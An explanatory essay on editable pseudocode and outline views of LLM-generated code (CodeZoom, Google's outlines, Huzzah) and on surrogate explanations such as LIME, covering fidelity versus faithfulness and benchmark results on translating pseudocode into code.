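# Editable pseudocode for AI-generated code, and simplified surrogate models such as LIME

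## What a simplified stand-in is, for a program and for a model

Many people now use large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on text and code, to write software from requests in ordinary language. Some LLM tools also show the user pseudocode, a description of the program's steps that mixes ordinary language with constructs such as "if" and "for" and that no compiler runs. When the user edits the pseudocode, the tool updates the program. In a related practice in machine learning, researchers fit a simple model to the outputs of one that is hard to understand, and people read the simple model instead. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations).

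In both cases, someone reads a short version in place of a long or obscure original. The short version is readable only because it leaves things out, so how far a reader can rely on it depends on what it omits and whether the reader can find that out.

### A function and its pseudocode

Suppose that a shop owner asks an LLM for a function that averages customers' star ratings and ignores the invalid ones. The LLM might return this, in the programming language Python:

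```
def average_rating(ratings):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for r in ratings:
        if r > 0:
            total = total + r
            count = count + 1
    return total / count
```

Pseudocode for the same function might read:

```
GOAL: compute the average rating;
Dependencies: none;
STEPS:
for (each rating in the list) {
    if (the rating is valid) {
        add it to the total and count it;
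    }
}
return the total divided by the count;
```

The layout roughly follows a small grammar devised for CodeZoom, a research tool for editing code through pseudocode (Ba, Thorgeirsson and Su, *Code Semantic Zooming*, 2025). The loop and the condition have a fixed form, and the rest is English. Many writers use a looser form. The TechTerms dictionary entry *Pseudocode* (2008) renders a line of the web language PHP as "if i is less than 10, increment i by 1". The PHP line is missing a dollar sign before its second "i", so PHP would reject it, but the English sentence reads equally well with or without the mistake.

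The pseudocode for the ratings function also leaves out details. It replaces the test `r > 0` with the word "valid", so a reader cannot tell what happens to a rating of zero or 600. If no rating passes the test, the count stays at zero, and Python stops with an error when the last line divides by it. A programmer might suspect this from the last line of the pseudocode, but a shop owner probably would not.

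The formality pseudocode needs depends on taste and purpose. The computing-dictionary entry *pseudolanguage* allows anything from a project team's own habits to a notation strict enough for automatic syntax checking. It adds that people, not computers, must interpret the result. This last point is now partly out of date because an LLM can write a program from pseudocode, though the computer still runs the program and not the pseudocode.

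When a tool generates code from pseudocode, the pseudocode is an intermediate representation, a form between the user's request and the finished code. Pseudocode that summarises existing code becomes an intermediate representation only when somebody edits it and has the code rewritten to match. This rewriting is usually the job of a coding agent, an LLM that uses tools to read, write and run code in a project.

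### A prediction and its weighted words

Ribeiro's blog post *LIME* (2016) includes an example for a model. The model is a classifier, which learns from examples to sort inputs into categories. It sorts messages from old internet discussion groups by whether they came from a group on atheism or one on Christianity. This classifier is a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees (500 here), each a branching series of tests on the words in a message. It sorted 92.4% of the test messages correctly.

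For one message the forest gave "atheism" a probability of 0.57, and that was the right answer. LIME's explanation of the prediction is a list of six words with weights. Two of the entries are these:

| Word in the message | Weight towards "atheism" |
|---|---|
| Host | 0.14 |
| NNTP | 0.12 |

A weight estimates how much the probability would fall if the word were absent. Without "Host" and "NNTP", the forest should return about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and Ribeiro reports that the actual result was close to that. Neither word has anything to do with religion. "NNTP" is the protocol that carried such messages, and both words belong to the technical header at the top. Another header word, "Posting", appears in 21.6% of the training messages, and only two of those came from the Christianity group. The forest was relying on a quirk of the collection that would not help with documents from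 anywhere else, and the accuracy figure did not reveal this.

A forest of this size is a black-box model, meaning that people can observe its outputs but its workings are hidden or too complex to read. The list of weighted words is a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to imitate a black-box model's outputs. The list counts as a model because anyone can delete words from the message, add up the remaining weights and get a number. A surrogate is global if it covers all inputs and local if it covers inputs near one case. This list is local because it covers variants of a single message. LIME finds the weights by querying the black box on altered copies of the input and fitting a simple model to the outputs.

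### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity and faithfulness are different qualities of a simplified version, though writers on the subject often use the two words interchangeably. Fidelity is how closely the simplified version's outputs agree with the original's on a stated set of inputs. Faithfulness is whether an explanation correctly describes how the original produces its outputs, which requires more than matching them.

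The "stated set of inputs" matters a good deal. The six-word list agrees with the forest on variants of one message, but it would return the same number for every message that contains none of the six words, whatever the forest returned. Ribeiro and colleagues point out more generally that fidelity near one case does not imply fidelity everywhere, since a feature can matter greatly near that case and hardly at all across the whole range of inputs.

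Fidelity is also agreement with a model and not with the world. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, gives a neat demonstration. He trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. His measure of fit, with *f* for the network and *g* for the surrogate, was

R² = 1 − (average of (*f* − *g*)²) / (variance of *f*),

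which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a surrogate no better than always guessing the network's average prediction. The surrogate scored 0.92 against the network. Against the actual costs, on the corresponding measure, the network scored 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67, while a plain linear model that Eshbaugh trained directly on the costs reached 0.78. Anyone who wanted to understand insurance costs would have done better to ignore both the network and its surrogate and read the plain linear model. This is one dataset and one small network, so the result establishes that the gap can occur, not how common it is.

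Faithfulness is harder to check, because two procedures can agree on every input and still work differently. For example, a program might sum the whole numbers from 1 to *n* by computing *n*(*n* + 1)/2, while someone describes it as adding the numbers one after another. The description has perfect fidelity, since it yields the right sum for every *n*, but it is unfaithful because the program uses a different method. For *n* equal to a billion, a reader who believed the description would expect a billion additions, but the program does one addition, one multiplication and one division.

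Terminology varies in the literature. Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation "locally faithful" when it corresponds to the model's behaviour near the case being explained, which is fidelity in the sense given above. They also concede that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. The same limit applies to pseudocode. If someone added every missing detail to the pseudocode for the ratings function, the result would be the Python function in another notation, and no shorter.

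### Reading the original and editing the copy

The two cases differ in what a reader can do when they doubt the simplified version. The ratings function is eight lines long, and anyone who knows Python can read it to find out what "valid" means. A real project may have hundreds of files, which few people want to read. Still, a reader who doubts one line of the pseudocode can read the code behind it, or run that code on an input such as a rating of zero and check the result.

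A reader who doubts LIME's list has no such option. The prediction depends on all 500 trees together, and nobody could hold them in mind even if they were printed out. Some neural networks are even harder to read because they represent each word as a long row of numbers that means nothing to a person. The reader can only query the model on more inputs. A small decision tree, however, is readable as it stands and needs no surrogate. The obstacle is often the model's size rather than its type. Ribeiro and colleagues note that even a linear model becomes unreadable once hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction.

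The two cases differ even more when someone edits the stand-in. If the shop owner changes "the rating is valid" to "the rating is between 0 and 5", a coding agent can rewrite the test in the Python function to match, which changes how the program behaves. If a reader deletes "Host" from LIME's list, the forest still uses the word because the edit doesn't affect it.

Marking changes on a LIME explanation does not change the model, so people who want to act on what they learn from it have to change the model itself. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this with a classifier for the same two discussion groups. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them to mark words in the explanations that should not count. The researchers then removed the marked words from the data and trained a new classifier for each participant. Ten people took part in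 the first round, and five people worked on each resulting classifier in the next two rounds, which produced 250 classifiers by the end. On average, these did better than the original classifier on a separate collection of web pages, although the participants knew nothing about machine learning.

A wrong LIME explanation misinforms its reader, which may be serious, but it doesn't change the model. Wrong pseudocode also misinforms its reader, and if the user edits it and has the code rewritten from it, the mistake can end up in the program.

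### Three things that pseudocode may match

Whether pseudocode is correct depends on whether it is judged as a description of what the user wants, what the generated program does, or how the LLM arrived at that program.

Only the user can judge whether the pseudocode matches what they want. Ba and colleagues give the example of a request for the sliding-tile game 2048 "with AI support", which could mean that the computer plays by itself or that it suggests moves to a human player. If the pseudocode has a separate branch for automatic play, the user can see which interpretation the tool used, and a user who wanted hints can object before going further.

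Whether the pseudocode matches what the program does depends only on the pseudocode and the code, not on what the user wants. Anyone can check by comparing the two or by running the code on tricky inputs.

Pseudocode can pass either of these tests and fail the other. Suppose the shop owner wants zero-star ratings to count, but the program discards them. If the pseudocode shows them being discarded, it matches the program but not the owner's wish, and the owner can see the problem and correct it. If it shows them being counted, the owner approves it without learning that the program discards them. This second failure is more dangerous, and an LLM can easily produce it if it has the original request when it writes the pseudocode, since it may describe the program the user asked for instead of the one that exists.

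Pseudocode can describe a program entirely faithfully without explaining how the LLM arrived at it. For example, the LLM may have written `r > 0` instead of `r >= 1` because its training data held many similar functions, because another file in the project suggested the test, or by chance, since LLMs commonly pick their words with some randomness. In CodeZoom the agent writes the pseudocode from the code file, so the pseudocode can at best be a good description of that file. When the pseudocode comes before the code, it shows the reader what the LLM had to work from, but not how the network turned "valid" into a particular test. LIME is aimed at explaining how a model came to its output, though for classifiers.

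### Where the ideas come from

Pseudocode is much older than LLMs, and for most of its history programmers wrote it before the program. IBM's manual *An Introduction to Structured Programming in PL I* (1977) presents pseudocode, flowcharts and a finished program for the same application. In a 1985 message headed *Re: Program Design Languages*, Tom Reid, an engineer at the American research organisation MITRE, described how programmers wrote structured English with keywords such as IF and WHILE and refined it step by step into procedures. For Reid, the English stated what a procedure was to accomplish, not how. O'Reilly's *Pseudocode for Pros*, an extract from the programming handbook *Code Complete*, instead defines pseudocode as a notation for how a routine will work. This disagreement matters for editing because a user who edits only the description of what the code should accomplish leaves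 every decision about how to do it to the LLM.

Donald Knuth went further and put the explanation and the program in one file. In *Literate Programming* (1984), he urged programmers to concentrate on explaining to people what they want a computer to do. In his system, WEB, a processor called WEAVE turned the file into a typeset document for readers, and another called TANGLE turned it into a program for the compiler. His worked example prints the first thousand prime numbers, and its plan has two English steps, "Fill table p with the first m prime numbers" and "Print table p". These look like pseudocode, but Knuth had written the exact code for each step elsewhere in the file, and TANGLE replaced the step with that code.

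In WEB, the code in the document is the code that the compiler receives, but nothing ensures that the English describes it correctly. Knuth's conclusion that the program and its documentation were consistent, since both came from the same source, therefore holds only for the code. He could have given the name "Print table p" to code that did something else. He also acknowledged that the English names were incomplete. He found it a mistake to put all the assumptions about variables into the name of a step, even though a reader would strictly need them to understand that step in isolation. An LLM loosens the connection between the English and the code further, because it generates the code for an English step afresh each time and may produce something different.

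Surrogate models have a separate history, which Eshbaugh traces to Craven and Shavlik's 1995 work on extracting decision trees from trained neural networks. In 2016, LIME added a method for explaining single predictions that needs only outputs from the model, so it applies to any classifier.

In October 2024, Lex Fridman interviewed the founders of Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor, and the discussion included a proposal to read and edit a whole codebase as pseudocode. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Cursor Team*, Michael Truell, one of the founders, objects to building software through a chat box alone because the programmer gives up many small decisions about what exactly to build. He suggests that a programmer might edit a pseudocode view of the codebase and have the changes made in the underlying code, while still being free to work in the code itself. He calls this a "fuzzy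 idea" and says that time will tell whether it works. He was still worried about control in 2025, when Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Cursor CEO warns vibe coding builds ‘shaky foundations’*, reported him warning against "vibe coding", the habit of describing a program in plain language and leaving the code to the LLM. CodeZoom, which appeared a year after the interview, is close to what Truell described.

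## How users edit pseudocode and the system updates the code

CodeZoom adds pseudocode files to a software project and leaves the code files where they are. Ba and colleagues built it as a set of "skills", folders of written instructions that a coding agent loads for particular tasks. The instructions total about 2,000 lines and work on top of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An ordinary LLM follows them to do all the translation from code to pseudocode and back.

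### Finding the right file and zooming in

In a project that uses CodeZoom, every folder has a `navigation.md` file that lists the folder's contents, briefly describes each item, and gives the order in which the parts run. Every code file also has a pseudocode file beside it, such as `main.py.pseu` for `main.py`.

Ba and colleagues use the game 2048 as their example. The navigation file shows that the program starts in `main.py`, where the user chooses whether a person or the computer will play. In either case, `board.py` tracks the tiles, and the `AI` folder contains the search for good moves in automatic play. Someone who wants to change what human players see can therefore open the pseudocode for `main.py` and ignore the rest. In an unfamiliar project with hundreds of files, this could save a lot of reading. But a wrong description in the navigation file could send the user to the wrong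 place.

The agent writes the pseudocode from the code, using the grammar and one worked example in its prompt. If a line is too vague, the user can ask for more detail. In the 2048 example, the user asks the agent to "Clarify the AI mode in line 10 at main.py.pseu", and the agent replaces that line with five more specific ones. The user can also ask the agent to shorten a passage. Ba and colleagues call both operations semantic zooming, which changes the pseudocode but not the program.

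Zooming partly makes up for what a short version leaves out, because the reader can ask for the missing detail. If the shop owner zoomed in on "the rating is valid", the agent should show that the code checks whether the rating is above zero. But the owner would first have to suspect that "valid" needs explaining, and the pseudocode doesn't mark which words hide a decision.

When starting a new project, a developer can instead write the design as coarse pseudocode, have the agent turn it into code, and then zoom in to settle the details.

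### Adding a move suggestion to 2048

Suppose the user wants the game to suggest moves to human players. They can type a new line into the pseudocode or ask the agent, in ordinary language, to add it. A simplified version of the edited passage might look like this:

```
if (the player chose AI mode) {
    let the AI play until the game ends;
} else {
    suggest next move based on a simple heuristic algorithm;
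    read the player's move and apply it;
}
```

The new line begins with "suggest". A heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as preferring the move that merges the most tiles.

CodeZoom keeps a backup of each pseudocode file. After the user edits a file, CodeZoom compares it with the backup and passes the difference to the agent, which revises `main.py` to match. The agent then rewrites the pseudocode from the revised code, so the user reads a description of the new program rather than their own edit. If the agent has put the change in the wrong branch, the new pseudocode should show it there, and the user can edit it again. This check is more reliable if the agent works from the code file alone, because seeing the user's edit could lead it to describe the requested change instead of what the code does.

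The agent uses the comparison with the backup to identify what changed, but the comparison may include more than the user's edit. In Ba and colleagues' example, the backup lacks the lines that zooming produced, so these apparently count as differences too, although they describe what the code already does. The agent has to recognise that only the user's new line requires new code.

The new line also doesn't specify which heuristic to use, whether the suggestion appears on every turn or only on request, or how the game displays it, so the agent has to choose. The user can afterwards zoom in on the regenerated line to see what the agent chose, and then replace "a simple heuristic algorithm" with a particular rule. This makes the pseudocode more exact only where the user cares about the details.

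Each zoom, edit or update in CodeZoom needs at least one LLM call, which currently includes the relevant code file and its pseudocode. Ba and colleagues report typical response times of a few seconds for programs of one or a few files. They expect CodeZoom to become impractical for projects with thousands of files unless it sends only the relevant parts and stores the pseudocode of unchanged files. They intend it for experienced programmers who know how their code should be structured. They leave build errors and debugging to the underlying agent. In their study of 26 master's students, participants reported understanding their code better with CodeZoom than with Claude Code alone.

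### A deliberately small grammar

Ba and colleagues define the form of the pseudocode in Extended Backus–Naur Form, a standard notation for grammars. In plainer notation, their rules come to this:

```
file   =  GOAL, then Dependencies, then one or more steps
step   =  a sentence
       or while (condition) { steps }
       or if (condition) { steps }, with optional "elif" and "else"
       or for (condition) { steps }
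```

The goal is one sentence stating the file's purpose. The dependencies are the other code files this one relies on, so a reader who cannot find a piece of logic knows where to look. Only the steps have internal structure, and within them only "if", "while" and "for" have a fixed form.

Ba and colleagues say that without a grammar, LLMs often misread the structure of the pseudocode while zooming. Braces remove the ambiguity by showing exactly which steps belong to a loop or a branch. They kept the grammar small so that users would have fewer rules to learn. CodeZoom therefore has no rules for declaring variables or their types, which keeps its pseudocode close to everyday language.

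The grammar therefore specifies when a step happens, but not what the step does. In the ratings function, it shows that the program adds a rating to the total only if the condition holds, but the condition can be any English sentence, such as "the rating is valid" or "the rating is between 0 and 5". The grammar also has no rule for functions or classes, the units into which programmers usually divide a file, so the English has to describe those divisions.

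Read literally, the published rule for a description allows letters and digits but no spaces, so a program that enforced it would reject nearly every English sentence. This is presumably a slip, since Ba and colleagues say in their text that a description is a natural-language sentence. It matters little in practice because the grammar goes into a prompt, and an LLM can follow the intended rule.

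### Google's outlines inside the code

CodeZoom puts the short version in a separate file. Researchers at Google have proposed displaying it among the lines of code that it describes. Shi, Altınbüken and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Outlines for Code*, define an outline as a set of short prose statements that divide a piece of code into sections, with one statement summarising each section. In their format, an outline of the ratings function could look like this:

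```
def average_rating(ratings):
    #* Start with a total and a count of zero.
    total = 0
    count = 0
    #* Add up and count the valid ratings.
    for r in ratings:
        if r > 0:
            total = total + r
            count = count + 1
    #* Return the average.
    return total / count
```

Python ignores everything after a "#" on a line, so the statements do not affect the program. The asterisk distinguishes them from ordinary comments. An editor could also hide the code and show only the outline, or let the reader click a statement to jump to its code.

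An outline has no formal "if" or "for". For example, "Add up and count the valid ratings" covers both a loop and a condition. This makes it less exact than CodeZoom's pseudocode about the order of events, but a reader who knows Python can see what "valid" means from the test `r > 0` two lines below.

An outline can hide details that matter when a user edits it. One of Shi and colleagues' examples is a function that plans a tour of several points by always going to the nearest unvisited one. It starts with a table of the distances between all the points. According to the outline, the function marks the current point as visited. This is true, but the code does it by overwriting a column of the table with infinity. Someone who read only the outline might add the statement "also return the table of distances" and get a table made up mostly of infinities. An LLM that updates the code might detect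 the problem because it has access to the code, but the user could not have foreseen it from the outline.

Shi and colleagues accept that outlines leave such things out. They intend an outline to help a developer understand the main steps quickly, not to document every detail or replace the code. They say explaining tricky design decisions is too important to leave to an LLM. Professional developers rated 90% of the generated outlines acceptable or better.

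An LLM could add an outline to existing code by rewriting the whole function with the outline statements included, or by returning only the statements and their line numbers. Rewriting the function makes the output longer, and the LLM may accidentally change the code. Returning line numbers leaves the code unchanged, but a statement may be inserted in the wrong place.

### Letting the LLM finish a change

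Shi and colleagues propose that editing either the outline or the code should update the other. When a developer changes the code and then pauses, the editor could give an LLM the old code, the old outline and the new code, and ask for a new outline. This addresses an old problem with comments, which tend to go out of date because developers forget to update them. Some developers may prefer to request the update themselves and review it before accepting it.

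A developer can also start by editing the outline. Rewriting a statement changes the logic of that section, and adding one prompts the LLM to write new code. Deleting a statement prompts the LLM to remove its code and any other code the program no longer needs. Developers can also move statements to reorganise a program, and the LLM then has to adjust the code when one step depends on the result of another.

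A prototype called Finish Changes combines both directions. The developer begins a change in the code, the outline or both, and the LLM completes it. The prototype gives the LLM the code and the outline from before and after the developer's edits. The LLM lists what the developer has changed, reasons about what else must change, and writes the new code with the new outline inside it. In one demonstration with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, the developer changed a variable's value, and the LLM wrote a new description in the outline and changed the variable's type throughout the code. In another, the developer replaced one word in the outline, and the LLM changed several lines of code and the function's documentation.

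The four texts give the LLM more information than a bare request would. If a developer changes "valid ratings" to "ratings from 1 to 5", the LLM can use the old wording and its matching code to identify that the change concerns `r > 0` and not the division at the end. However, the texts don't specify how far the change should extend. Another function in the project may use the same test, and the developer may or may not want that to change too. Shi and colleagues advise developers to review the resulting code carefully, which limits how much time the method can save.

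They also suggest using an outline before any code exists. The LLM would propose an outline, or several with different approaches, and write the code only after the user has corrected and approved one. Correcting a sentence at this stage should be easier than finding the same misunderstanding in finished code. Most of these uses remain proposals. Finish Changes is a working prototype, but the editor that displays outlines throughout a file is a mock-up containing real LLM-generated text.

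### Writing the pseudocode yourself

CodeZoom and Google's outlines can both start from existing code, while other systems only turn what the user writes into code. CoLadder, which Ryan Yen and colleagues presented in 2024, arranges prompts in blocks at several levels, so a user can break a large request into smaller ones. Ba and colleagues describe it as a one-way translation from prompts to code through multiple layers, and contrast it with their own two-way method. If a programmer changes the code directly, a one-way translation does not update the blocks to match.

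In *Huzzah*, the software engineer Daniel Vaughn (2026) proposes an editor in which people write the pseudocode themselves and keep it. He was tired of writing long English instructions to coding agents, and he objected that the instructions disappear once the agent has acted on them. A chat also records a series of changes, so nobody can tell from it what the program is now supposed to do. Vaughn wants each prompt to be a lasting description of the program.

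His example is fizz buzz, a common programming exercise. A program counts upwards and prints "fizz" for multiples of 3, "buzz" for multiples of 5 and "fizz buzz" for multiples of both. In Huzzah the user writes a few lines of pseudocode in a file named `fizz_buzz.hz` and saves it, and the editor generates the code. The original pseudocode says `loop 100`. To let the caller choose the number, the user changes two lines to read:

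```
fizz_buzz(n)
    loop n
```

When the user saves again, the editor finds the changes and sends them to the LLM as the prompt. The LLM then regenerates the affected code.

Vaughn defines no grammar for the pseudocode, so users can write however they like. His examples show how much this relies on the LLM to infer what they mean. The fizz buzz pseudocode puts the rule for multiples of both 3 and 5 last. A program that tried the rules in order and stopped at the first match would print "fizz" for 15 instead of "fizz buzz". An LLM will almost certainly get this right because its training data contains many examples of fizz buzz, but it has no such examples of a company's own discount rules. In another example, a function named `remove_item` filters a shopping cart by an item's identifier. In most programming languages, "filter" means keeping the items that match, so the LLM has to infer from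 the function's name that it should discard them.

The public version does less than the article proposes. In his launch post on the forum Hacker News, danielvaughn (2026) calls it a proof of concept. He says it generates code when the user saves, stores the pseudocode alongside that code, and keeps a source map, which records the lines of code that each line of pseudocode produced. He also says he has not tested it on whole modules or folders, and is building a desktop version that can work with a computer's file system. He guesses that a line naming the function and its location will usually be enough to link files. The article adds that the method suits new projects better than existing ones and may run into trouble at scale. Vaughn's evidence so far is that he enjoyed using it in his first trials, which is a fair reason to continue but little evidence that the code is correct.

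### When the code and the pseudocode disagree

Any system that keeps both pseudocode and code needs a source of truth, meaning the version that prevails when they disagree. Shi and colleagues choose the code, because natural language is ambiguous. CodeZoom in effect does the same, since its agent changes the code to match an edit to the pseudocode, then rewrites the pseudocode from the finished code. In the discussion of his post, danielvaughn describes Huzzah as having "two equivalent sources".

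The pseudocode and the code can stop matching when a programmer edits only one of them. Suppose a programmer fixes the ratings function by hand so that a list with no valid ratings no longer causes an error, but doesn't change the pseudocode. With Google's outlines, the LLM would read the new code and update the outline. In CodeZoom, the pseudocode would be out of date until the agent next regenerated it, but the agent would have access to the fixed code and could preserve the fix. In Huzzah, as Vaughn describes it, the system updates the code from the pseudocode but not the other way around, so the pseudocode would not include the fix. The LLM might then reintroduce the error the next time someone edited that part of the file.

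A reader of Vaughn's post raised a similar problem. If a user corrects the program by telling the LLM something that isn't in the pseudocode, that information is lost, and a later change can undo the correction. Another reader pointed out that a person looking for a bug may read the pseudocode, assume that the LLM translated it correctly, and miss the bug every time. Vaughn's source map could lead that person to the relevant code if they decide to look.

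Vaughn still has a good argument for valuing the pseudocode. When people wrote code by hand, the code showed what they wanted the program to do, apart from their mistakes. When an LLM writes it, some of the code reflects a person's decisions and some reflects the LLM's guesses, and nothing in the file marks which is which. Pseudocode that a person wrote preserves the decisions. CodeZoom loses some of this record because regeneration can replace the user's sentence with the agent's description.

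The code should be the authority on what the program does, because the computer runs it, but pseudocode written by a person should be treated as better evidence of what that person wanted. If the two disagree, someone has to decide which is wrong, and a system that silently overwrites either one removes the evidence that a decision was needed.

### Fixed rules or free form

A fixed grammar makes the structure of the pseudocode clear to the LLM and to other readers. Free-form pseudocode is quicker to write and lets the author be precise in some places and vague in others. One reader of Vaughn's post objected that precise pseudocode calls for a compiler, while imprecise pseudocode leaves decisions to the LLM. This is true, but these tools are meant to leave some decisions to the LLM. For example, a shop owner may care which ratings count but not how the program stores its running total. Problems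 arise when the LLM makes a decision that the user would have wanted to make.

Free-form pseudocode may also become harder to understand over time. *Pseudocode Is Not Durable*, an essay about published algorithms, observes that authors imitate the programming languages they know, so pseudocode in old papers resembles COBOL and pseudocode in recent papers resembles Python. Readers from another period may find it ambiguous and have no way to recover what the author meant. This weakens Vaughn's hope that pseudocode will serve as a lasting record of intent. The problem is less serious than for a printed algorithm, because Huzzah keeps the generated code next to the pseudocode, so a later reader can at least see how an LLM once interpreted it.

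Another reader suggested a compromise in which people write as they please and the LLM reformats the result into a standard layout. This extra translation could change the meaning, so the author would need to check the reformatted version before the LLM wrote any code from it.

### Rewriting everything or only what changed

A system could regenerate the whole program from scratch after each edit, which would leave no leftover code from earlier versions. But the LLM would have to remake every decision that the pseudocode doesn't specify. In the ratings function, `r > 0` might become `r >= 1`, which also fits the word "valid". The two tests give the same result for whole numbers, but the new one discards a rating of half a star. An edit to an unrelated line could therefore change the average that customers see.

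CodeZoom, Finish Changes and Huzzah all avoid this by showing the LLM what the user changed. CodeZoom passes on the difference from the backup, Finish Changes supplies the old and new versions of both texts, and Huzzah uses the difference as the prompt. The existing code preserves decisions that the pseudocode doesn't record, but it also preserves bad guesses from the first round until somebody notices them.

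To change only the affected code, the system must identify it. Huzzah's source map could identify the lines that came from an edited line of pseudocode, but it cannot by itself identify other code that relied on them. For example, if the user changes ratings from numbers to letters, the code that adds them up must change as well, even if its line in the pseudocode stays the same. To handle this, Finish Changes asks the LLM to reason about the consequences of an edit before it writes anything, though the LLM can miss some of them.

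Small errors also add up over many edits. Ba and colleagues illustrate this for programming through chat alone, using a hypothetical success rate of 95% per round. If the rounds were independent and nobody corrected the errors, the chance that everything was still right would fall below half after 14 rounds. The same arithmetic applies to pseudocode edits, except that the user has another opportunity to catch an error after each edit.

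### Plans and specifications in coding agents

Several readers asked danielvaughn how Huzzah differed from features that coding agents already have. Claude Code, for example, has a plan mode, in which the agent studies the project and writes a plan before changing any files. The user can ask for revisions and then approve the plan. Amazon's Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit support spec-driven development, in which the user reviews written requirements, a technical design and a list of tasks before the agent writes the code.

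A coding agent's plan, like pseudocode, lets a person correct a misunderstanding while it is still easy to fix. But a plan describes work to be done, such as adding a field to one file and updating two others, so much of it is no longer useful once the agent has finished. Pseudocode describes the steps of the program itself, so it stays useful for as long as it matches the code. For the 2048 game, a plan might include "add a function for suggesting moves to `main.py`", whereas the pseudocode would show that the suggestion comes before the player's turn.

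A specification describes what the program must do, and usually not how. For example, "Customers see the average of all ratings from 1 to 5" is a requirement that would still hold if the program used a different calculation. This suits people who know what they want but not how to program it. One reader noted that even Vaughn's fizz buzz example uses "modulo", the operation that finds a remainder, so whoever writes it must already know how to solve the exercise. Vaughn accepts that ordinary language is probably easier for people who don't know this.

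Before building Huzzah, Vaughn tried writing specifications in a variant of Gherkin, a structured format for describing how a program should behave in particular situations. He found that this worked reasonably well, but the resulting code was hard to understand because nothing linked each rule to the lines that implemented it. A source map between the specification and the code could provide some of these links, though a single requirement often depends on code in many places.

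One advantage of Gherkin over pseudocode is that its descriptions can be turned into automatic tests. Another reader described having an agent do this and then write code until the tests passed. For the ratings function, a description might state that a product with no valid ratings shows the words "not yet rated". The test would fail if the function divided by zero.

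## How reliably models turn pseudocode into code

CodeZoom, Finish Changes and Huzzah rely on an LLM to turn an edited line of pseudocode into correct code. Several research groups have measured how often models succeed, mostly on short programming puzzles. The results depend heavily on who wrote the pseudocode and how much it left out.

### What the pseudocode leaves open

The pseudocode for the ratings function fits many different programs. It does not give the type of a rating, and if a web form delivers ratings as text, the program must convert them to numbers before adding them. It does not cover an empty list, so one program might return zero and another nothing. A program given a rating of "five" could skip it, stop, or log the problem. The pseudocode also lists no dependencies. A real shop would probably keep its ratings in a database, with the code that reads them in another file,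 and the LLM would have to look up or guess the names used there.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Isolating Language-Coding from Problem-Solving*, give an example of pseudocode in which a missing type matters. The pseudocode works backwards through a list and stops when the position falls below zero. In Rust, the length of a list is an unsigned number, which cannot be negative. If the code uses that type for the position, subtracting one from zero either stops the program with an error or produces an enormous number, depending on the build settings. Only Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the strongest model tested, converted the position to a type that allows negative values. This problem doesn't arise in Python, where any whole number can be negative.

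An LLM may also fill the same gap differently each time. Ouyang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, had ChatGPT attempt each programming task five times and found that identical prompts could produce completely different answers. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), which compares C++ code written by people and by AI, allowed for this variation by having each model solve each task three times, because a single attempt might misrepresent how often its code contains security flaws. Pseudocode should reduce the variation by fixing the order of the steps, but any details it leaves out can still vary.

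### One line of pseudocode for each line of code

In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) avoided many of these gaps by using very detailed pseudocode. They collected 18,356 C++ programs that solved easy problems on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and paid 59 people on Mechanical Turk to describe the programs line by line. A typical description is "set min_i to j if A[min_i] > A[j]". The descriptions were only slightly shorter than the code, with about eight words and symbols per line compared with nine in the code.

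The system used an older kind of neural network that translated each line of pseudocode separately. The network produced 100 candidate translations per line, each with a probability. The system then built whole programs by choosing one candidate for each line, starting with the most probable combination. It compiled each program, ran it on example inputs, and stopped when one gave the right output for every input.

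The network's top-ranked translation of a line was correct 84–87% of the time. But a program usually needs every line to be right, and the top-ranked translations were all correct in only 18.2% of programs for unfamiliar problems and 32.0% of programs with descriptions by unfamiliar workers. Trying up to 100 combinations of candidate translations raised the overall success rate from about 25% to 44.7%. Searching for longer could help only so much, because in 44.8% of the programs for unfamiliar problems, at least one line had no correct translation among its 100 candidates.

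The 44.7% also depended on compiler feedback, since 88.7% of the failed attempts did not compile. The compiler reports a line number with each error, but the real mistake was on a different line 21.7% of the time, so Kulal and colleagues tried two ways of finding it. One was a neural network that predicted the faulty line. It worked better when the system had few attempts left, but a wrong prediction could steer the search away from the correct program. The other compiled only the beginning of the program and, if that failed, ruled out every program with the same beginning.

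One description read "s is half", meaning that the variable `s` contains the word "half". The network's most probable translations instead divided `s` by two, as if it were a number. The basic search made 1,511 attempts before it got past this mistake, while the search that compiled the beginnings of programs succeeded after 413. *Graph-based, Self-Supervised Program Repair from Diagnostic Feedback* (2020) used the compiler's message to rewrite the faulty line, which could produce a translation that was not among the original candidates. One version of its model made the right repair in a single step 53% of the time on SPoC programs.

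### Giving the model a working solution

Wu and colleagues built PseudoEval, a benchmark of 1,060 pieces of pseudocode, to test whether LLMs fail at programming puzzles because they cannot find a method or because they cannot write it correctly in a given language. They took popular solutions from LeetCode, a site for programming practice, and checked that each one passed the site's tests. They then had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning LLM, summarise each solution as pseudocode without types or language-specific features.

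Ten other models wrote programs from the original problem and, separately, from the pseudocode. They were GPT-4o-mini and nine models with at most 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. This table gives the average share of programs that passed all the tests at the first attempt:

| Language | From the problem | From the pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 38% | 75% |
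| C++ | 35% | 66% |
| Rust | 28% | 46% |

The gains were largest on hard problems. GPT-4o-mini solved 7% of the hard Python problems from their descriptions and 76% from pseudocode, which is unsurprising because the pseudocode contained the solution. The remaining failures are more informative for anyone who edits pseudocode. Even with a correct method in the prompt, the average model got a quarter of the Python programs and more than half of the Rust programs wrong. These error rates would be slightly higher if Wu and colleagues had not removed 22 items that no model could solve in ten attempts, failures they attribute to wrong pseudocode.

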